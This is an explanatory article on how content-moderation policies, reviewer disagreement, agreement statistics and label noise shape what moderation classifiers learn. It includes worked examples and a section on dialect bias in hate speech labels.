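
The rewrite removes the disagreement about the first two posts. The clause on rejected statements covers the first, and the clause on legal rights covers the second, even if its wording is polite. All three of reviewer A's labels change, as does one of reviewer B's.

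Both reviewers had given the third post the same label, and the new rule reverses it. The rule doesn't mention stereotypes, so it narrows the policy as well as clarifying it. The policy writers may have intended this. If they didn't, every reviewer will now give such posts the same wrong label, and the mistake will be harder to notice because the reviewers agree. The writers could add a clause on demeaning stereotypes, but they would then have to define "demeaning".

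### From split labels to a classifier

Reviewers fill the gaps in a rule with their own views, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. What the classifier learns from the resulting labels depends on how the platform collects and combines them.

Suppose 60% of reviewers share reviewer A's reading of "offensive", 40% share reviewer B's, and each post goes to one reviewer at random. About 60% of posts like the one about the bus will then have the label "violates". With the penalty formula described earlier, a score of p on these posts costs on average

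−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

This is lowest where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the score for all such posts towards 0.6, an average that matches nobody's reading of the rule. The service acts on all of these posts if the threshold is 0.5, and on none of them if it is 0.7. The engineer who sets the threshold has in effect decided what "offensive" means, probably without realising it.

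If several reviewers label each post and the platform keeps only the majority verdict, nearly all these posts will be labelled "violates", provided enough reviewers vote. The classifier then learns to apply reviewer A's reading with confidence, and the recorded labels no longer show that some reviewers read the policy differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that majority voting had this effect on the chatbot data. Most demographic groups consistently considered unsafe some kinds of reply that the overall majority had labelled safe, so a model trained on the majority's labels would not learn to flag them.

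The choice of annotators has a similar effect. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of attitudes to reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work that trained models on the same data with labels from different groups of annotators. The models' performance differed significantly according to the annotators' first language, age and education. These differences don't show which group interpreted the policy as its writers intended.

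### Opposite verdicts from equally accurate classifiers

Classifiers can also disagree when they learn from the same labels. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained 40 versions of one language model on the same dataset of toxic and harmless statements. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that performed worse than a publicly available reference model and tested the other 35 on four datasets.

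On 34% of the items, at least two of the 35 classifiers gave opposite verdicts. The figure was 24% when the team repeated the experiment with a second model and a different training dataset, keeping 16 of 20 versions. Adding more versions can raise these figures but not lower them, because one differing verdict is enough for an item to count. Two classifiers picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of items for the first model and 6.9% for the second, which is a better guide to what happens when a company replaces one classifier with another.

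These rates would probably be lower on everyday content, because several of the test datasets consist of statements meant to be hard for classifiers. The reference model was right 83% of the time on one of the four datasets, but only 58 to 68% of the time on the others. Still, a person whose post is removed cannot know that an equally accurate classifier would have left it up, and the company cannot know either unless it trains several classifiers and compares them. Conflicts were also unevenly spread. With the first model, they affected about 35% of statements attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men.

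All the versions of a model had learned from the same labels, so policy wording did not directly cause these conflicts. But on two further datasets that recorded each annotator's verdict, the classifiers conflicted more often over items on which the annotators had disagreed. The classifiers were not given those disagreements, so the items seem to have been hard for both people and models. The classifiers also conflicted over items on which the annotators were unanimous. A clearer policy might therefore prevent some of these conflicts, but not those that arise from training alone.

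### Using disagreement to find unclear wording

When labels are supposed to follow a policy, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as a problem to fix, because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Revising guidelines used to be slow, since each revision meant briefing reviewers again and waiting for new labels. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early way to speed this up with a language model. Policy experts wrote a guideline and used it to label a small number of examples. GPT-4 then labelled the same examples using the guideline, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 to explain its label, looked for the wording that had caused the difference, and clarified it. They repeated this until they were satisfied with the policy. OpenAI reported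 that the process cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

Chakrabarti and Willner, who had led the trust and safety team at OpenAI, later developed a method that needs no expert labels at the start. They used it to prepare training data for CoPE, their policy-reading classifier, and called it binocular labelling. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The team writes a policy by hand. This is the main version.
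2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning. The team corrects any awkward or obscure language in this alternative version.
3. SafetyKit, a labelling tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a collection of posts according to the alternative version.
4. SafetyKit labels the same posts again according to the main version.
5. The team sets aside every post that received the same label twice and reviews only the mismatches. For each one, people keep whichever of the two labels is the more faithful reading of the main version.
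6. Using these cases and SafetyKit's explanations of its verdicts, the team revises the main version. It then has the new text reworded and repeats the whole process.

The team stops when the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. F1 normally compares a classifier with ground truth, but here it compares two passes by the same tool. It equals twice the number of posts flagged in both passes, divided by the sum of the numbers flagged in each. Suppose SafetyKit flags 100 posts under one wording and 90 under the other, with 80 in common. F1 is then 160 ÷ 190, or 0.84, and the team has 30 mismatches to review. If SafetyKit flags 98 and 95 posts after the team revises the policy, with 88 in common, F1 is 176 ÷ 193, or 0.91. The team can stop, although 17 posts still get different labels under the two wordings. People resolve the remaining mismatches by hand before the labels become training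 data.

The vague rule about offensive content shows why rewording can be useful. If the alternative version bans "insulting material about protected communities", SafetyKit might flag the post about deaf people under the original wording but not under the new one, because it contains no insult. The team would then trace the mismatch to the word "offensive". Comparing the wordings also saves a lot of work, because nobody has to read the posts on which they agree.

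### What agreement between two wordings can show

Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one from which independent readers reach the same conclusions without conferring, with an F1 of at least 0.9. Their loop instead measures whether one tool, SafetyKit, produces the same results from two wordings. Human reviewers may still disagree about a sentence that SafetyKit applies consistently.

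The tool can also be consistently wrong. "Protected communities" is no more specific than "protected groups". If GPT-4 interprets both phrases as excluding disabled people, it will pass the post about deaf people both times, and nobody will review it. The team will see only the mistakes that depend on wording. Repeating the process may also fit the policy to one model's interpretations, since each revision is meant to help SafetyKit interpret the text more accurately.

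Using different models would be a stronger test, because they do not all make the same assumptions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between models to find principles that need definitions, examples or explicit edge cases. In a process based on this idea, He and colleagues revised rules to reduce disagreement across a panel of models, and also told the models how to interpret the rules. Both changes made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

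But models may agree more readily than people do. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites earlier findings that language models disagree less than human annotators on safety tasks. In its own study, five models labelled AI responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair still gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of items. Disagreement among models can reveal that a policy is ambiguous, but their agreement is weaker evidence that people will find it clear.

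Even when models and people read a policy the same way, their reading may not be what the policy's writers intended. OpenAI's older loop is better at catching this because it compares the model's labels with those of experts who know what the policy is for. But its small set of examples covers only the problems the experts thought to include. A combined method could use rewording to find unclear passages across thousands of posts, then have the experts decide what those passages should mean.

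### What precision costs

Detailed rules help. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, bringing it closer to the share that people flagged. F1 improved by up to 25%. But detailed policies are long. They count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's, of which more than 21,000 are enforcement details. When they asked two models to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated, about 40% of Bluesky's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may exist for rare cases, but someone still has to maintain them and reviewers have to learn them. Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledge that the precise policies they recommend can be onerous to write and so repetitive that people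 find them hard to read.

Precision can also defeat the purpose of a rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted verdicts to depend only on the text, so they avoided criteria that require a reader to infer an author's intentions. The rewritten rule above does the same by requiring a post to reject a hateful statement "expressly". If someone quotes the man on the bus and adds only "Charming", most readers will recognise the sarcasm, but the post still violates the rule. Every reviewer could apply the rule correctly and remove a post that the policy's writers would have wanted to keep. Chakrabarti and colleagues regard the wisdom of such verdicts as "immaterial" to training, which is reasonable when the aim is to teach a model to follow instructions, but a platform that acts on the verdicts has to consider whether they are wise.

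He et al. note that lawmakers sometimes use vague language deliberately, choosing broad standards to win agreement on a text and to leave room for circumstances they cannot foresee. Courts and agencies then work out what the standards mean, and their decisions bind or guide later ones. Without such institutions, each reader has to interpret a broad standard alone.

Large platforms have a limited version of this arrangement, since the specialists who handle escalated cases can consider what the platform was trying to achieve. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that this is too slow for all but a tiny fraction of decisions. The specialists can correct the decision on the sarcastic post if a reviewer escalates it, but a rule that leads to the wrong decision on a common kind of post will produce more mistakes than they can correct one at a time.

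## What agreement between reviewers shows

A platform can rarely look up the right label for a post, so it usually checks its labels by seeing whether reviewers agree. Two or more people label the same posts without conferring, and the platform counts how often their labels match. This measures reliability (how consistently different reviewers give the same label) but not correctness (how often labels match the verdict the policy intends).

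*Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) explains reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1°C on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4°C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. But if the manufacturer printed its scale two degrees too high, every reading will be about two degrees off, and taking more readings will not reveal the error.

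### Reliable labels and correct labels

Low reliability limits how often reviewers can be correct. When two reviewers give opposite labels to a post that the policy settles, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of such posts, their average error rate on those posts is at least 15%. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) makes the same kind of comparison between nine classifiers, each trained on a different public dataset, using three million YouTube comments about American news videos. The classifiers split five to four on about 10% of the comments, so at least four of them were wrong about each of those comments.

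High reliability does not guarantee that labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, infer from consistent labels that people have "internalized a similar understanding" of their guidelines. That shared understanding may still differ from what the policy's writers meant. Reliability and correctness can each be high or low, and the four combinations call for different remedies.

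| Agreement | Correctness | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Reviewers read a clear policy as its writers do | Let one reviewer label each post, and keep checking samples |
| High | Low | Reviewers share a misreading | Compare labels with the policy writers' own verdicts, then correct the guideline or the training |
| Low | Low | The policy is ambiguous, or reviewers lack training or context | Find out which, then rewrite the rule, retrain the reviewers or show them more context |
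| Low | High, once votes are combined | Reviewers make scattered individual mistakes | Keep several reviewers per post, or train them better so that fewer will do |

The last combination can occur despite the ceiling because platforms often use the majority verdict as the label. If five reviewers are each right on 75% of posts and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on only 62.5% of posts, but the majority is right on about 90%.

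A shared misreading of the policy is the hardest of these problems to notice because the reviewers still agree with each other. If reviewers learn to flag every post that contains a listed slur, they will agree almost perfectly but mislabel every post that reclaims or condemns a slur. Further training on the same instructions could add to the errors by teaching the few reviewers who still disagree to do the same. Only a comparison with verdicts from someone who knows the policy's intent can reveal the error, so Pinterest measures reliability and correctness separately.

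### Agreement when violations are rare

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of posts on which reviewers agree, but it can be high even when they often disagree about which posts break the rules. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 posts. Each flags 30, but only 15 of those are flagged by both. Both pass 955 posts, so they agree on 970, or 97%, even though each passes half of the posts the other flags.

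Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise if the reviewers' verdicts were unrelated. With a for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e).

Two reviewers who each flagged 3% of posts at random would both flag 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of them and both pass 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Expected agreement e is the sum, 0.9418. With an observed agreement of 0.97, kappa is (0.97 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or 0.48. The reviewers achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

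When both reviewers flag equally often, the formula for kappa simplifies to (s − p) ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of posts each reviewer flags and s is the share of one reviewer's flagged posts that the other also flags. Here p is 0.03 and s is 0.5. If violations are rare, kappa is close to s, and the many harmless posts that both reviewers passed hardly affect it.

Published figures for raw agreement can hide the same problem. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of about 24,000 tweets that reported 92% agreement on hate speech. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% of all the tweets were called hate speech unanimously.

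Kappa also falls when violations are rarer, even if reviewers are just as careful. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of violations, wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts and make their mistakes independently. If half of all posts violate the policy, they agree on 90% of posts and kappa is 0.80. If only 1% do, they agree on 98% of posts but kappa drops to 0.42, because each reviewer now flags more harmless posts than violating ones and the two seldom wrongly flag the same post. A lower kappa for self-harm than for nudity may therefore mean only that self-harm is rarer.

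Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. It also occurs with Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, which is also 0.48 in the example above. Alpha calculates chance agreement from one flagging rate pooled across reviewers, while kappa uses each reviewer's own rate, and alpha adds a correction for small samples (AgreeStat, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*). Alpha's advantages are practical, since a team can use it with more than two reviewers and with missing labels, provided that each post it counts has at least two labels.

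Zec and colleagues point to the advantages of a third coefficient, AC1, which K. L. Gwet designed to overcome kappa's limitations. Gwet assumed that reviewers are certain about some posts and guess at random on the rest, so they can agree by chance only on posts where at least one of them guesses. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimated it from the balance of verdicts, reasoning that a lopsided split suggests little guessing. Chance agreement is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of posts flagged. In the example, chance agreement is only 0.058 and AC1 is 0.97.

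Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p) is really the rate at which two reviewers flagging posts at random would disagree. For any fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as violations become rarer, even though that agreement becomes easier to reach by chance. Two people who each flagged a random 3% of posts would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.94. AC1 is therefore a poor choice for rare violations, because a platform could not use it to tell trained reviewers from people flagging at random. Kappa or alpha is more informative, especially alongside s, the share of flags that a second reviewer repeats.

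### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Agreement coefficients describe a group of reviewers and do not identify the careless ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a method for estimating each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene were working on errors in patient records, but their method is now a standard way to combine crowd labels.

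A simple version shows why this is possible. Suppose reviewers A, B and C label thousands of posts, and each is right with a fixed probability, written c with the reviewer's letter. If their errors are independent, A and B agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. With agr(A,B) for their rate of agreement, this means that

2 × agr(A,B) − 1 = (2c(A) − 1) × (2c(B) − 1).

Each pair of reviewers gives one such equation, so there are three equations for three unknowns. If A and B agree on 86% of posts, A and C on 77% and B and C on 74%, one solution is that A is right 95% of the time, B 90% and C 80%. The same numbers also fit if A is right 5% of the time, B 10% and C 20%, so choosing the first solution means assuming that reviewers are right more often than wrong.

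Dawid and Skene's full method gives each reviewer separate error rates for violating and harmless posts, and proceeds as follows:

1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with the guess to estimate that reviewer's error rates and the prevalence of violations.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each post violates the policy, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
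4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose 10% of posts violate the policy. Reviewer A catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 10%. If A flags a post and the other two pass it, the probability that it violates the policy is

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.66.

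All of this depends on reviewers making independent errors. Among posts with the same correct label, a reviewer must be no more likely to mislabel the ones that another reviewer mislabelled. This condition fails when reviewers misread the policy in the same way. Suppose an expert who knows the earlier rule that a chatbot may not discuss fireworks, and four ordinary reviewers who do not, all label the same 1,000 replies. Everyone flags 200 obvious violations and passes 700 harmless replies. Only the expert flags the remaining 100, which are about fireworks.

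The expert made no mistakes, and the four ordinary reviewers missed a third of the violations. But the majority vote labels those 100 replies harmless, so in step 2 the four appear to have made no mistakes, and the expert appears to have wrongly flagged 100 of 800 harmless replies. Repeating the steps doesn't change this result. The method assumes that reviewers make errors independently. If they did, all four would miss the same violation only about once in 81 times, so the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence that the replies are harmless.

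In practice, reviewers often err in the same direction. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier finding that amateur annotators were more likely than experts to mislabel posts as hate speech. Several versions of one company's language model, such as those that voted on labels for Qwen3Guard, may also make the same mistakes. Platforms can reduce the problem by mixing posts that experts have already labelled into reviewers' work and using them to estimate each reviewer's error rates.

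### Disagreement as information

Kappa and the Dawid-Skene method both treat disagreement as a defect. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this assumes a single ground truth and ignores genuine variation, for instance where several answers are plausible. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from outside moderation, in which ten people described a sound in their own keywords. Five wrote "animal" and three wrote "dog barking", but a majority vote kept only "animal" and discarded the more precise description.

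Some apparent disagreement also comes from the format of the labels. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in online comments, reviewed the cases where their answers had differed. They had all originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and stopped counting compatible answers as disagreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, they considered one another's interpretations valid.

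Zhang, Guo and colleagues distinguish disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains regardless. Gordon and colleagues tried to measure the second kind in data used to train toxicity classifiers. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people. It also contains about 100,000 ratings by people who saw the same comment again, so the researchers could see how often raters contradicted themselves.

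When 55–60% of annotators called a comment toxic, people who rated it twice changed their answer 29% of the time. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability f, two of their answers differ with probability 2f(1 − f). Setting this equal to 0.29 gives an f of about 0.18. The researchers then removed these estimated slips from the recorded split to estimate how many people hold each view, a procedure they call disagreement deconvolution. If a share q of annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (q − f) ÷ (1 − 2f), so a 60–40 split becomes about 65–35.

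They then scored classifiers by comparing each decision with ten labels drawn from the corrected split, instead of with one majority label. One of their measures was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, for which guessing gives 0.5. A popular classifier's ROC AUC fell from .973 to .726, and its recall fell from .827 to .499. The ROC AUC of an imaginary classifier that always predicted the majority label fell from a perfect 1 to .734. By this measure, the real classifier was almost as good as a perfect predictor of the majority, and most of its apparent errors came from people who disagreed with the majority. Scores on tests of object recognition and word meanings fell far less.

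The correction is only partly accurate. For 577 comments, at least one person had rated the comment three or more times, which gave a better estimate of that person's usual answer. On those comments, deconvolution moved measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the accuracy calculated from the repeated ratings.

One experiment supports the broader point that a classifier's score against one set of labels may not match people's experience of it. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences about laptops and jackets. Three were equally accurate, at 73%, but people thought a classifier less accurate when it got easy sentences wrong. Someone whose own post a platform has removed may be less forgiving of mistakes on hard cases than these participants were.

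Researchers can also preserve disagreement by changing how they train a classifier. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each verdict, so a comment that six of ten called toxic gets a target of 0.6. Training then uses the same averaged penalty as in the earlier example of reviewers with two readings of "offensive", but here the researchers keep the split on purpose, and the model can learn which comments divide people. Other methods keep each annotator's labels, or have the model predict the amount of disagreement. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) measures disagreement by how far the average vote is from 0.5. It avoids entropy, a more common measure of uncertainty, because entropy hardly changes when votes are nearly even, falling only from 1 bit for a 50–50 split to 0.97 for 60–40.

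*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites experiments in which keeping disagreement in the training data improved models' performance and made their scores better estimates of probability. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) cites surveys that found this kind of training usually did at least as well as training on single labels.

### One decision under one policy

A platform still has to keep a post or remove it, however accurately a model predicts the split in opinion. Gordon and colleagues make this point against relying on soft labels alone, giving the example of YouTube, which must eventually decide whether a video can earn advertising money.

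The Jigsaw annotators were also giving their own views of what is toxic, which is descriptive annotation. If 35% of them disagree with a decision, that is an estimate of the share of people who would object to it, which a company may want to know. It does not mean the decision is 35% wrong under a policy. A reviewer who forgets the exception for condemning slurs has made a mistake, and a classifier should not learn to repeat that mistake as often as reviewers make it.

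Gordon and colleagues doubt that clearer rules would remove most of the disagreement. They cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech barely improved agreement, and another in which experienced moderators of a Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a short definition also did not help, but detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. The amount of disagreement that rules cannot remove therefore depends partly on how much the policy's writers are willing to settle.

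The full range of opinion is most useful in products that let people set their own filters, and while a platform is writing its policy and needs to know whom a rule would offend or silence. Once the platform has a policy, the labels used to enforce it should record one verdict wherever the policy gives one. Reviewers' individual votes are still worth keeping, because a split may reveal an unclear rule or a post that needs a more careful decision.

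### Using disagreement to choose posts for human review

Wawer and Chudziak tested whether disagreement among language models can identify posts that people should review. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five sets of instructions, so that it judged each post as a moderator concerned with harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of these five "agents" chose to keep or remove the post and explained why. The researchers used another model to measure how similar the explanations were. They counted the agents as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same choice.

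The test used 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a public dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. Human disagreement is scored from 0 to 1.

| Agents' verdicts | Agents' justifications | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Similar | 41 | .59 |
| Agree | Different | 197 | .34 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | .73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | .81 |

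People disagreed most about the posts on which the agents gave similar reasons for opposite verdicts. One such post accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and ruining what the writer's own side had made. The agents cited much the same features, but those focused on harm and community norms favoured removing the post, while those focused on free expression and the law favoured keeping it.

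The researchers tried to predict which posts were in the quarter with the most human disagreement, which they treated as the ones to send to people. Their method, which used both the agents' verdicts and their justifications, reached a ROC AUC of .72 and an F1 of .59. Counting only the agents' votes gave .66 and .50. A classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement did about as well as the new method, with .73 and .56. Sending every post to a person would give an F1 of about .40, so the gain is moderate. Results were similar with two other language models, but the advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

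Wawer and Chudziak suggest that posts on which the agents agree for similar reasons are candidates for automatic decisions. Their figures give little support for this, because people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where the agents agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 such posts, so the difference may be due to chance. They acknowledge that the written justifications may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts. They tested the method only against annotators' disagreement and did not check whether professional moderators made better decisions on the posts it selected.

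If the policy is ambiguous about an escalated post, another ordinary reviewer only adds another vote, whereas someone with authority over the policy can settle the case and clarify the rule. Posts that all five agents misread in the same way would not be escalated, so a platform would also need people to check a random sample of the posts on which the agents agree.

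## What wrong labels in the training data do to a classifier

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the correct ones. The harm it does to a classifier depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones. A language model may lose only a few points of accuracy when a fifth of its training labels are wrong. Yet even when fewer than one label in a hundred is wrong, a classifier can learn to remove an entire kind of acceptable post.

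### Three kinds of label noise

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) sorts label noise by what the errors depend on. Under uniform noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, as when a reviewer sometimes clicks the wrong button. Class-dependent noise depends only on the post's correct label. For example, reviewers might miss 40% of threats, slurs and spam alike, and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable posts. Content-dependent noise varies with what the post says. Reviewers who don't know a dialect may label most posts correctly but flag friendly messages written in it.

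When violations are rare, even a low rate of random labelling errors can make most "violates" labels wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts violate the policy and reviewers mislabel 5% of posts at random. They will label 950 violations and 4,950 acceptable posts as "violates", so 84% of the posts with that label are acceptable. A classifier can still learn from such data, because most violations and most acceptable posts have the right label.

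### What a classifier learns when reviewers miss violations

Take all the posts that a classifier cannot tell apart, and let v be the share of them that violate the policy. An ideal classifier would give these posts a score of v. Now suppose that reviewers miss a share a of violations and wrongly flag a share b of acceptable posts. The posts labelled "violates" then consist of the violations that reviewers caught, (1 − a)v, and the acceptable posts that they wrongly flagged, b(1 − v). Training pushes the score towards the share of posts with that label, so the classifier learns

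(1 − a)v + b(1 − v) = (1 − a − b)v + b.

If reviewers miss 40% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable posts, the learned score is 0.58v + 0.02.

| True probability of a violation | Learned score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

A service that acts on scores above 0.5 presumably wants to remove posts that are more likely than not to violate its policy. With these labels, it acts only when the true probability of a violation is above (0.5 − 0.02) ÷ 0.58, or about 0.83. It leaves up a post with an 80% chance of violating the policy, and it misses many actual violations.

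If reviewers miss more than half of all violations, a classifier trained on their labels scores even content that certainly violates policy below 0.5. In the Google comparison of crowd and expert labels, the crowd majority missed 60% of the conversations that experts called unsafe and flagged 8% of those that experts called safe. If those rates were the same for every kind of conversation, a classifier trained on the crowd's labels would never give a score above 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

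Uniform noise is the special case in which a and b are equal. A true probability of 0.5 then gives a learned score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 still works. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that other thresholds do not. If reviewers mislabel 10% of posts at random, learned scores range only from 0.1 to 0.9, so a service that automatically deletes posts scoring above 0.9 will delete none.

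### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b add up to less than 1, the learned score rises linearly with the true probability, so the classifier still ranks posts in the right order even though its scores are off. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits work from 2015 with proving the corresponding result for training, that a model with the best possible ROC AUC on labels with such errors also has the best possible one on correct labels.

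Because the wrong labels leave the order of the scores unchanged, moving the threshold is enough to repair the classifier. A true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a learned score of (1 − a + b) ÷ 2, which is 0.31 in the example. A service that acts on scores above 0.31 will make the decisions it originally wanted.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the penalty used in training instead, a method known as loss correction. Let V be the ordinary penalty for a score when the label is "violates", and H the penalty when it is "does not violate". The corrected penalties are

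- for the label "violates": ((1 − b)V − aH) ÷ (1 − a − b)
- for the label "does not violate": ((1 − a)H − bV) ÷ (1 − a − b)

In the example these come to 1.69V − 0.69H and 1.03H − 0.03V. Reviewers give 60% of violating posts the label "violates" and 40% the other label, so the average corrected penalty for a violating post is

0.6 × (1.69V − 0.69H) + 0.4 × (1.03H − 0.03V),

which equals V apart from rounding. That is the penalty the post would have received with the correct label. For acceptable posts the average is H in the same way. Over many examples, the errors cancel and the model learns the scores that correct labels would have taught it.

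Natarajan and colleagues also describe a simpler method, which weights mistakes on posts labelled "violates" by 0.69 and mistakes on the others by 0.31. This has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold to 0.31. On an artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Loss correction divides by 1 − a − b, which magnifies chance variation in the labels, so training needs more data as a + b approaches 1. A platform also has to know the two rates, which it can estimate by having experts relabel a sample. Most importantly, the method assumes that the rates are the same for every kind of post.

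### When reviewers misread one kind of post

Menon and colleagues show that when error rates vary with the content, the same formula holds for each kind of post, but each kind has its own a and b. The consequences, however, are quite different.

Suppose 1% of posts violate a policy on slurs, and another 0.5% quote a slur to condemn it, which the policy allows. Reviewers miss 40% of the violations and wrongly flag 70% of the condemnations, but label everything else correctly. Only 0.75% of all labels are wrong, yet the classifier learns to score a clear violation at 0.60 and a condemnation at 0.70.

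No threshold can fix the classifier's ranking, which now puts the condemnations above the violations. Any threshold low enough to catch the violations also removes the condemnations, and a threshold of 0.65 removes only the condemnations. Correcting the loss with average error rates would not help either, because the average rate of wrong flags is well under 1%.

The classifier learns the mistake more reliably when the same reviewers supply more labels. A small sample may contain too few condemnations for the classifier to learn anything definite about them, and most may even have the right label by chance. In a large sample, about 70% will have the wrong label, and the classifier's score for them will settle near 0.70. If reviewers flagged every post that quoted a slur, the labels would contain no information about which of those posts violated the policy, and no statistical method could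 recover it.

Errors that depend on a post's content do not always have these effects. Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold of 0.5 still works if, for each kind of post, errors in both directions are equally common and affect fewer than half of the labels. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the ranking of posts is preserved if errors are most common on borderline posts and become rarer as posts get clearer. They consider this a reasonable description of human labelling, since people make more mistakes on harder items. A reviewer who is unsure about borderline insults may therefore do less damage than one who confidently misreads an exception in the policy.

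### Dialect and hate speech labels

The best-known misreading that classifiers learned concerns African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two public datasets of tweets labelled by crowd workers. One had about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other had about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They used a statistical model to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first dataset (r = .42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = .35).

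They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets from the same dataset. The table gives the false positive rate, which is the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier wrongly labelled with it.

| Training data | Wrongly given label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second dataset | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

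These are errors even when judged by the crowd workers' labels, so the classifiers exaggerated a pattern that was already in the data. The problem didn't show in overall accuracy. The first classifier matched the crowd workers' labels for 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in white-aligned English, probably because crowd workers had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and the classifier rarely missed that label.

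The pattern also appeared in a separate collection of tweets, where the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators did not recognise African American English. To test this, they asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets, telling some of them each tweet's likely dialect and asking others to consider the author's likely race. Workers given neither prompt said that a tweet in African American English could be offensive to anyone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed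 their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

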